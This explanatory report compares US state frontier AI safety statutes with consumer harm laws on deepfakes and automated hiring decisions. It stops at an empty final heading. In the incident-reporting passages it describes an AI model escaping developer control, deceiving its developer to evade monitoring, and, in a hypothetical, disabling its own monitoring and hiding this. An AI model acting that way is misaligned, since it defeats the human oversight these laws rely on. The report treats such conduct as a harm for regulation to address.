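# Should frontier AI safety rules and consumer harm rules be governed separately?

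## The two classes of AI law and four ways to separate them

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the binding rules come from the states, and they fall into two classes, frontier safety rules and consumer harm rules. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires companies such as OpenAI and Google to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, including a biological attack that one of their models helps someone carry out. A 2026 Colorado law, SB 26-189, requires an employer that rejects a job applicant partly because of a software score to explain the software's role to the applicant within 30 days.

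Politicians, companies and advocates disagree about whether the same arrangements should govern frontier AI safety rules and consumer harm rules. The dispute matters because members of Congress keep drafting bills to override state AI laws, and such a bill can cover both kinds of rules or only one.

### What belongs in each class

A frontier safety law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage, disclose or report catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), supplies the standard definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion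 in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

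"Consumer harm law" is a looser label for statutes on deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), discrimination by automated decisions, and disclosure and safety duties towards users, including children. These statutes have little in common except that they protect identifiable people in ordinary dealings, such as someone applying for a flat or a teenager talking to a chatbot. Colorado's statute on automated decisions applies to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services, with exceptions.

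Both classes distinguish the developer, which builds a model or system, from the deployer, which uses it or offers it to others, but they define "developer" differently. In SB 53 it means whoever trains the frontier model, while in the Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) it means whoever sells or supplies the decision software, regardless of the firm's size or the software's complexity. A start-up that builds a résumé-ranking tool on another company's model is a developer under the Colorado act but would ordinarily fall outside SB 53.

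### The legal vocabulary

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt expressly, by listing in a statute what states may no longer do. Courts can also find preemption by implication, for instance where federal rules are so pervasive that they occupy a whole field. Even then, the field tends to be narrow. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) gives the example of nuclear power, where courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants, but many other state laws about those plants survived. An executive order does not preempt state law by itself. President Trump signed one against state AI laws in December 2025, and the laws stayed enforceable (Schmidt, *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*).

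A federal rule can be a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress required developers to report dangerous incidents within 15 days. A state could still demand a report within three days if the rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A statute that preempts state law usually contains a savings clause, which lists the state laws it leaves in force.

Savings clauses often protect generally applicable law, meaning law such as negligence or fraud that does not single out AI. It can be unclear which laws qualify. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, examined a proposed federal moratorium that exempted generally applicable laws. Haykel judged that the moratorium might still preempt a Texas privacy statute, because the statute lets people opt out of automated profiling and so arguably regulates AI without naming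 it.

A private right of action lets injured people sue under a statute themselves. Colorado's law doesn't create one, so only the state's Attorney General, not the rejected applicant, can sue over a missing explanation. The applicant can still sue for discrimination under the state's older civil rights law, and the company's compliance with the new statute is no defence.

### Four meanings of "governed separately"

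Governing the two classes separately could mean giving them separate statutes, levels of government, liability rules, or enforcers. A legislature can choose any one of these without the others.

Separate statutes are the most visible form of separation and probably the least important, since a single act can contain distinct sets of rules. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. It also regulates AI companions, which are chatbots able to sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) also lists rules on hiring software, embedded data that marks AI-generated media, and children's use of social media. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), a law firm alert, describes the result as "a set of separate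 AI bills linked together". The frontier and companion parts have their own definitions, starting dates and penalties, so they are about as distinct as they would be in two acts.

Most of the political fighting is over which level of government should regulate AI. Bullock's rule of thumb is that states have the stronger claim over local problems that affect residents' health, safety and welfare, which fall under what lawyers call the police power, while the federal government has the stronger claim over interstate commerce and national security. Bullock places frontier development largely on the federal side. The moratorium that Haykel studied made no such distinction. The House version would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, and Haykel expected it to curb frontier bills such as New York's and void an Illinois law on AI in hiring. The Senate struck the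 moratorium in 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1.

Later drafts vary in scope. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a framework that would block state laws on AI development for three years, which would mainly affect the frontier class. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. California has already separated the two classes by level of government on a smaller scale. SB 53 preempts city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but that clause does not affect local rules on other subjects.

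Liability rules determine who pays, to whom, and on what proof. They can differ even where the level of government is the same. Bullock suggests that a federal bill with whistleblower and transparency rules for frontier developers could preempt only the matching state rules. Under such a bill, the publication duties would become federal, while a victim's negligence claim would stay in state court under state law. Congress could also do the opposite, leaving every state AI statute in place but capping the damages that a court may award after a catastrophe.

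Enforcers are the offices that receive reports, investigate and sue. California divides these jobs for frontier models. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to the Office of Emergency Services, while the Attorney General brings any action for penalties. In Connecticut one Attorney General enforces both the frontier rules and the companion rules. The statutes in California, Colorado and Connecticut combine these choices in different ways:

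| Rules | Class | Who must comply | Who can sue under them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: publication and incident reports | Frontier safety | Developers of frontier models | Attorney General only |
| California SB 53: whistleblowers | Frontier safety | Developers of frontier models | Employees who suffer retaliation |
| Connecticut act: whistleblowers | Frontier safety | Developers of frontier models | Attorney General, for up to $1,000 per violation |
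| Connecticut act: AI companions | Consumer harm | Operators of companion chatbots | Attorney General only |
| Connecticut act: children on social media | Consumer harm | Social media platforms | The state and private plaintiffs |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consumer harm | Suppliers and users of decision software | Attorney General only |

*SB 5 in Five*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the private right of action for Connecticut's social media rules comes from the state's general consumer protection law. The companion rules rest on the same law, but the legislature barred private suits for them. The consumer class therefore includes both rules that individuals can enforce and rules that only the state can enforce. SB 53 also contains both kinds.

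### The case for separation and the main reply

Supporters of separate treatment point to differences in the evidence, in the regulated parties and in political support.

Software already screens job applicants, and a researcher or a plaintiff can count the people it rejects. The catastrophes that frontier laws address are largely forecasts. SB 53's findings describe a "concern" that advanced systems "could have" dangerous capabilities. Writing in November 2025, Bullock described as speculative both the hypothetical harms of powerful future systems and the fear that state laws were choking innovation. One argument is that such different evidence calls for different tools, with compensation and case-by-case enforcement where harms are frequent, and plans and early warnings where a single event could be too large for any court to repair. Existing laws follow this logic only loosely. Connecticut's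 consumer rule for companion chatbots takes the form of a small safety framework, requiring operators to publish in advance their protocols for detecting and answering signs of suicidal intent.

MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, considered SB 53 novel because it targets the companies that build models, while other laws target the businesses that use AI tools with customers. A handful of very rich developers can afford safety teams and quarterly risk summaries, but a landlord or a dental practice cannot, and has no frontier model to assess. This difference in who is regulated seems the firmest of the three, although it describes the hiring laws much better than the chatbot laws, because OpenAI and Google both train frontier models and run chatbots for the public. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users could plausibly meet Connecticut's definition of a companion,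 and the company behind it would then owe duties under both parts of the act. The act does exempt a firm that only supplies a model to someone else's companion service, to the extent that the firm does not control how the service uses it.

The political difference between the two classes is less clear. The California Legislature (2025) lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as sponsors of SB 53. The technology trade group TechNet opposed the bill unless amended, according to the California Assembly, whose analysts cautioned that some groups' positions might not reflect late changes to the text. The bill passed the state Senate 37–0 and the Assembly 45–7. Those margins suggest that frontier rules, at least in the form of transparency duties, can draw wide support in one state. Political support for consumer harm laws varies. Schmidt notes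 that the executive order of December 2025 spared state child safety laws, while officials singled out Colorado and Illinois, whose laws address discrimination, along with California and New York. On that evidence, a law protecting children has better prospects in Washington than a law against biased hiring software, though both are consumer harm laws.

Opponents of separation reply that both kinds of harm come from the same companies and the same design choices. A developer decides how long to test a model before release, which requests the model should refuse, and how closely to monitor its use. Each decision affects both whether the model will help someone make a weapon and whether it will encourage a distressed teenager to self-harm. The two kinds of rules also overlap on deception. Under SB 53, it is a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in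 a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Connecticut requires operators to stop AI companions from claiming to be human. A developer that is careless about deception when training its models might breach both rules through one mistake, and two regulators that didn't share information might each see only part of the problem.

The reply is strong for chatbots and image generators that run on frontier models. It is weak for a lender's credit-scoring formula, which Colorado's law can cover and which may not use any frontier developer's technology. Its strength also varies across the four kinds of separation. If one design choice causes both harms, that is a good reason for enforcers to share incident reports, or for a single office to handle both classes. It is much less relevant to whether Congress or a state legislature should write the rules, or whether the victim of each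 harm should be able to sue.

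## How state frontier safety laws work

### SB 1047 and its successors

California legislators first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024, with a much stricter bill than the one they later enacted. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training a model, developers would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or, for some kinds of incident, at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

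Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols but objected to selecting models by cost and computing power. The bill applied regardless of whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Consumer harm laws apply roughly these tests, so the veto was partly an argument against having a separate frontier class at all. Newsom nonetheless signed SB 53 a year later, which kept the 10^26 threshold.

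SB 53 dropped most of what SB 1047 would have required. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains, the new bill relied on transparency and left out the release ban, the mandatory shutdown capability and a proposed state Board of Frontier Models. The committee wanted to restore yearly audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted statute does not require audits.

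New York took a similar path. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state Senate passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she criticized broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. SB 315 was the first state law to require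 outside audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Of the three acts, only California's was in force in early December 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois delays its framework and audit duties until January 1, 2028. New York's regulator has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

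### Which companies and risks the laws cover

All three acts use the two thresholds in SB 53. A company is a frontier developer if it uses 10^26 operations to train a model, and a "large" frontier developer if it also has $500 million in revenue. The count of operations includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). In California and New York it also includes computing power the company intends to use, so the duties can begin before a training run reaches the threshold. The revenue figure covers the company and its affiliates over the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers. Only New York exempts universities, if they are accredited, in the state and doing academic research.

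The acts also define catastrophic risk the same way, with the same exceptions. The definition excludes risks from a model's output if people could find substantially the same information from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

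The requirement that harm come from a single incident does the most to keep frontier law separate from consumer law. Suppose a model, acting without supervision, defrauded three million people of $400 each. The loss would exceed $1 billion, and theft by false pretence is covered conduct, but a court might well count three million incidents instead of one. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have covered this case more easily because it also included a "scheme, or course of conduct", but legislators removed those words. A federal discussion draft published in 2026 has no single-incident requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

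### Registration and the safety framework

A large developer's first duty in New York and Illinois is to register. From January 2027 it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's contacts and main owners, which for a private company means anyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. The company must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. It renews the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Registration resembles a licence, but neither state makes it conditional on passing a safety test. California has no equivalent registration requirement.

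The main document in each state is the safety framework, which a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with. It must cover ten topics, including the capabilities that would make a model a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies in response, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail", a phrase that the California and Illinois laws omit. The company must review its framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it explains why.

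The acts leave each developer to set its own risk thresholds. One laboratory might decide that a model is dangerous once it gives a trained biologist useful help towards a weapon, while another might wait until the model can guide a novice through the whole process. Either choice could satisfy the statute. A large developer that then breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a civil penalty. The duties are procedural in that a company must have a plan, disclose it and keep to it, but the plan need not achieve any particular level of safety.

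A procedural duty can still restrain a company. None of the three acts forbids the release of a dangerous model, but a company might promise in its framework to withhold a model until certain safeguards work. Releasing the model early would then break the law, so for that company the promise would have some of the same effect as SB 1047's release ban.

Legislators seem to have chosen this approach because they had no agreed safety standard to impose. SB 53's findings, in AGORA's copy, state that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. The Assembly committee cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that early measures might be ineffective, while waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared. Requiring companies to publish their plans is a compromise between those risks,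 and it lets companies update the plans as quickly as the technology changes.

The drawback is that vague promises are safer for a company, since precise ones are easier to break. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match its competitors' level of detail. New York can do more, because its regulator can write rules and consider further publication requirements, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could match the rigour of the federal Commerce Department.

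### Reports at release and after an incident

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires those summaries in a machine-readable format. It requires transparency reports from 2027, a year before it requires frameworks, so the first reports will presumably draw on the frameworks that companies already publish for California.

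A developer may publish the report on the day of release, so state officials get no chance to examine the model before the public uses it. For models that stay inside the company, a large developer must instead send the state a confidential summary every three months of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the regulator to agree to it.

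Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, none of the three acts would require a report because of the theft alone. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required one, because it covered any unauthorized access to the weights. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can trigger a report without any injury, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke the deception.

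California gives the developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and Illinois give 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose that at noon on March 1 engineers find convincing evidence that a model has disabled its own monitoring and hidden this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The New York and Illinois reports are due by noon on March 4, and California's is due by March 16. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

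Incident reports are exempt from state public records laws in California, New York and Illinois. Officials instead publish anonymized totals once a year. The first totals are due from January 2027 in California, from January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

### Whistleblowers and outside audits

Because companies write the frameworks and most of the reports, regulators need another way to learn of problems that a company would prefer to hide. California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can take evidence of a violation, or of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. The danger need not involve a breach of law. Bullock considers that protection crucial because legal development could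 still create serious risks.

Large developers in both states must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation and report to officers and directors every quarter. A salesperson who found the same evidence would fall outside these sections and have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

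Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may insist on precautions, such as having the auditor read them on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

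The audit covers compliance and internal controls. An auditor must describe whether the company has substantially met its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the company's risk thresholds are sensible, so a company with a lax framework could pass. Bullock adds that auditors may compete to be the least troublesome, because the company pays them and Illinois has given its agencies no explicit power to write auditing rules. New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes has proposed a bill that would add third-party verification to RAISE.

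### Three invented developers

A company's duties under these laws depend on its size and on how it obtained its model. The examples below use three imaginary companies that all operate in California, New York and Illinois.

Northgate, a very large laboratory, trained its latest model with 5 × 10^26 operations and had $8 billion in revenue last year. Kestrel, a start-up with rich investors and few customers, spent $150 million on a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It had only $40 million in revenue, and no larger company controls it. Harrow, which sells software to chemical companies, had $700 million in revenue. It spent $40 million fine-tuning a model that Northgate had made freely available. Northgate had trained that model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and Harrow's fine-tuning used another 4 × 10^25.

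| Duty | California, in force | New York, from January 2027 | Illinois, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and pay a share of costs | No such duty | Northgate | Northgate |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Northgate | Northgate | Northgate, from 2028 |
| Publish basic facts at release | Northgate, Kestrel | Northgate, Kestrel | Northgate, Kestrel |
| Add risk summaries at release | Northgate | Northgate | Northgate |
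| Send summaries of internal-use risk | Northgate | Northgate | Northgate |
| Report critical safety incidents | Northgate, Kestrel: 15 days | Northgate, Kestrel: 72 hours | Northgate, Kestrel: 72 hours |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff | Northgate, Kestrel | No such duty | Northgate, Kestrel |
| Run an anonymous internal channel | Northgate | No such duty | Northgate |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No such duty | No such duty | Northgate, from 2028 |

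Kestrel is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short report at release, report incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers, so Kestrel would not face them.

Harrow is not in the table. It probably falls outside these laws, but that is not certain. Its finished model took 3.4 × 10^26 operations to train in total, well above the threshold, and the statutes count the original training run. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and Harrow itself used only 4 × 10^25 operations. The Illinois wording is looser, though the natural reading is the same. SB 1047 would have covered Harrow because it set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

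That leaves nobody clearly responsible for the effects of Harrow's changes. Northgate might have to report a critical safety incident involving Harrow's version, because developers must report incidents "pertaining to" their frontier models. But none of the acts settles whether a copy that another company has altered still counts as Northgate's.

### Where the triggers fail

Harrow escapes the acts because they measure computing power, and a company can produce a dangerous model without using much of its own. Newsom warned in his veto message that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so. The later acts do little about this. A model that can only design proteins is not general-purpose, so it falls outside all three acts however much computing power went into it. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as better training methods let developers reach the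 same ability with less computation.

Legislators still have good reasons to use computing power as the measure. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power does reasonably well on all three. A test based on a model's actual risks, which Newsom seemed to prefer, does badly on the first, because a company would have to build and evaluate the model to find out whether the law applied. The better criticism of SB 53 is that its threshold is hard to change. The July 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General revise the definition by regulation, but under the enacted law the department can only make recommendations to the Legislature.

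The revenue threshold is harder to defend. The Assembly committee proposed $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups, and the final statute raised it to $500 million. SB 53's findings refer to sparing smaller companies "behind the frontier", but Kestrel is a small company at the frontier. Revenue is an imperfect measure even of whether a company can afford compliance, since Kestrel could find $150 million for a single training run. RAISE originally used a training cost of $100 million instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Kestrel's model would have met that test. By contrast, the federal discussion draft would leave Kestrel out altogether, because it would exclude any developer without more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

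The revenue test also takes effect with a delay, because the acts use revenue from the previous calendar year. If Kestrel's sales passed $500 million in March 2027, it would not become a large developer until January 2028. The acts leave the widest gap for a company that sells nothing. If Kestrel kept its model private and used it to speed up its own research, it would have no release to report on and no duty to send summaries of internal risk to the state. Officials in California or Illinois might first hear of a problem from an incident report or a whistleblower, while New York's act covers only incident reports.

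## How deepfake, discrimination and disclosure laws work

The consumer harm laws described below apply based on what someone does with software, such as publishing a fake nude, ranking job applicants or offering a chatbot to the public. Unlike frontier safety laws, they do not count computing operations. A small company can therefore have more duties under them than a frontier laboratory does, and a business can take on new duties by finding a new use for a tool it already owns.

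### Deepfakes

Most state deepfake laws target the person who makes or spreads the fake. The main types cover sexual videos and elections, and Texas has both. Its sexual deepfake law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or distribute a fake sexual video of a real person without that person's consent. Its 2019 election law covers anyone who creates a deepfake video to injure a candidate or influence an election and has it published within 30 days of the vote. Florida and Wisconsin instead require labels on political advertisements that contain AI-generated material. Election deepfake laws are more vulnerable to court challenges because the First Amendment strongly protects political speech.

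Congress has legislated on intimate images but not on election deepfakes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the act made it a crime, from May 19, 2025, to publish intimate images of people, including "digital forgeries", without their consent in certain circumstances. It also gave websites and apps a year to set up a process for removing such images on request. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (Siegel, Xenakis and colleagues, 2026) explains that this duty took effect on May 19, 2026, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it.

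The removal duty applies to platforms that host material from their users, but not to email services or companies that only provide internet access. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, reads it as covering messaging and cloud storage platforms. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request giving the image's location and stating a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. After receiving a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The duty covers real photographs as well as fakes, so the platform doesn't have to work out whether AI was involved or which software made the image.

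The removal duty applies to a company that makes an image generator only if the company also hosts users' images. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 2026, covers makers directly. It forbids anyone to develop or distribute an AI system with the sole intent of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes. That wording covers an app whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs, but not a general image model that some customers misuse, so the law poses little legal risk to frontier developers.

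### Colorado's repealed duty of care

Colorado passed a broad law on discrimination by AI in 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as a person's job, home, loan or medical care. This definition depended on the decision rather than the technology, so it would have covered a simple statistical model that screened tenants but not a frontier model that only wrote poems.

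The act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. A company that followed the act's procedures would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the Attorney General could rebut this with evidence. For a deployer, the procedures included a risk management programme, an impact assessment at least once a year, and a report to the Attorney General within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

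Much of this would look familiar to a frontier developer. Colorado's SB 24-205 went further than SB 53 in one respect, by setting an external standard of care that a company could fail to meet even if its paperwork was in order.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Businesses objected that its risk management and impact assessment duties were too broad, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. In August 2025 legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026, according to an update to Werner (2024), *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit was pending, as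 Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

Senators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days after the court order. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The House had passed the original act 41–22 in 2024, so the weaker law had much more support. Polis signed the bill on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table compares the two acts, using the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) for the replacement.

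| Subject | SB 24-205, repealed | SB 26-189, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Software assists a decision and could alter the outcome | Software is more than a minor factor and does affect the outcome |
| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | None |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Deployers, except some small ones | None |
| Report of discrimination to the Attorney General | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
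| Notice before a decision | Directly to the consumer where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, including the software's contribution | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible, with an exception for urgent cases | If commercially reasonable |
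| Developer's documentation | To deployers and other developers | To deployers |

For a rejected job applicant, the change in what employers must explain may matter most. The 2024 act would have entitled applicants to the principal reasons for the decision. Under SB 26-189, an employer could apparently write that a scoring tool ranked the application low and that the recruiter read only the top of the list, without revealing why the score was low. The Attorney General's rules could narrow this gap. The August 2026 draft proposed substantial detail on these explanations, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

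Colorado's retreat resembles California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53, since legislators in both states dropped a duty to prevent harm and kept duties to document and disclose. But dropping that duty matters less in Colorado, because the state's older civil rights law already forbids discrimination in hiring, whether or not software is involved. No comparable older statute specifies how an AI laboratory must prevent a catastrophe.

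### What counts as influencing a decision

The new act's reach depends mainly on the words "materially influence". The software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending people. An employer might argue that its software never meets this test because a manager approves every rejection. The strength of that argument depends on whether the manager really considers each case or just approves it automatically.

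The Attorney General's office offered two alternative tests in August. According to Byte Back, both presume that software influenced a decision when certain factors are present, and both let the company rebut the presumption by showing independent human judgment. The tests differ in how hard the presumption would be to rebut, and Byte Back thought the second would leave more of today's tools uncovered. A revised draft in October kept a presumption, and Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for a narrower one on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect, because the office had kept the January start date.

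The act's long list of exclusions includes ordinary tools, such as calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets without machine learning, and activities such as advertising, content moderation and fraud prevention. It also includes chatbots that answer questions, if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids that use.

Sectors with their own regulators get special treatment, much of it new in 2026, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes. Insurers covered by Colorado's existing rules on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. A lender need not send a second notice if the notice required by federal credit law already contains the same information. Hospitals and other providers covered by the federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, but not when they hire staff. The act has no general exemption for small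 businesses. The old exemption for small deployers became unnecessary because the duties it covered were removed.

### A hiring tool built on another company's model

Suppose Juniper, a Colorado haulage company with 40 employees, buys a tool that scores job applications. The vendor, Tally, has 12 staff and built the tool on a general-purpose model from Northgate, the very large laboratory in the earlier example. All three do business in Colorado. The tool scores 200 applicants for a driving job, and Juniper's recruiter opens only the 20 highest-scoring applications. Dana ranks 150th because the tool misread the date on her licence and treated the licence as expired. Juniper rejects her on March 3, 2027.

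SB 26-189 covers the tool because its scores determined which applications a human would read. If the tool had only summarized the applications for a recruiter who then read all 200, the act would not apply.

Northgate, the largest of the three companies, may have no duties under the act. The maker of a component is a developer only if the component is designed, marketed, contracted for or otherwise intended for use in a covered tool. The maker is exempt if someone built the component into such a tool without the maker's actual knowledge. A laboratory that sells general access to its model and doesn't know about Tally's product is therefore not a developer. If Northgate had instead signed a contract to supply a model for ranking job applicants, it would be a developer.

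Northgate's duties would then be less clear. The act requires a developer to give documentation to each deployer of a covered tool it developed. Juniper is the deployer, but Northgate made only part of the tool. The 2024 act also required documentation for "other" developers, which would have helped Tally, but the Colorado General Assembly left those words out in 2026. Tally would be wise to cover documentation in its contract with Northgate.

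Tally has the main developer's duties. It must give Juniper:

- the tool's intended uses, and any uses it knows to be harmful or inappropriate
- the categories of data used in training, as far as Tally knows them
- the tool's known limitations and risks
- instructions for using and monitoring the tool, and for human review
- whatever else Juniper reasonably needs for its own notices to applicants.

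If Northgate updates its model and Tally should realize that the scores are likely to change materially, Tally must tell Juniper within a reasonable time. The qualification about what Tally should realize matters because a vendor that rents a model may know very little about how the laboratory trained it. Tally must also keep records for at least three years.

Juniper has the most duties to Dana. Before using the tool, it must give notice, which can be a prominent link beside the application form. By April 2, it must send her a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's part in it, explain her rights, and tell her how to ask for more information. On request, she can learn the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as Tally has supplied this information. Juniper must also keep its own records for three years.

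Dana can have the licence date corrected, but not the score itself, because the act excludes scores, predictions and opinions from correction. She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider primary evidence such as the licence, and may not simply default to the score. Juniper must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it might be able to refuse if, say, 180 rejected applicants ask at once. If Juniper has already hired someone, a successful review may come too late to get Dana the job.

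If Tally runs the tool on its own servers and sends Juniper only a shortlist, Juniper would have to explain a process it never saw. The Attorney General's office has asked for views on how to divide duties in such cases, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026).

### Biased software without biased intent

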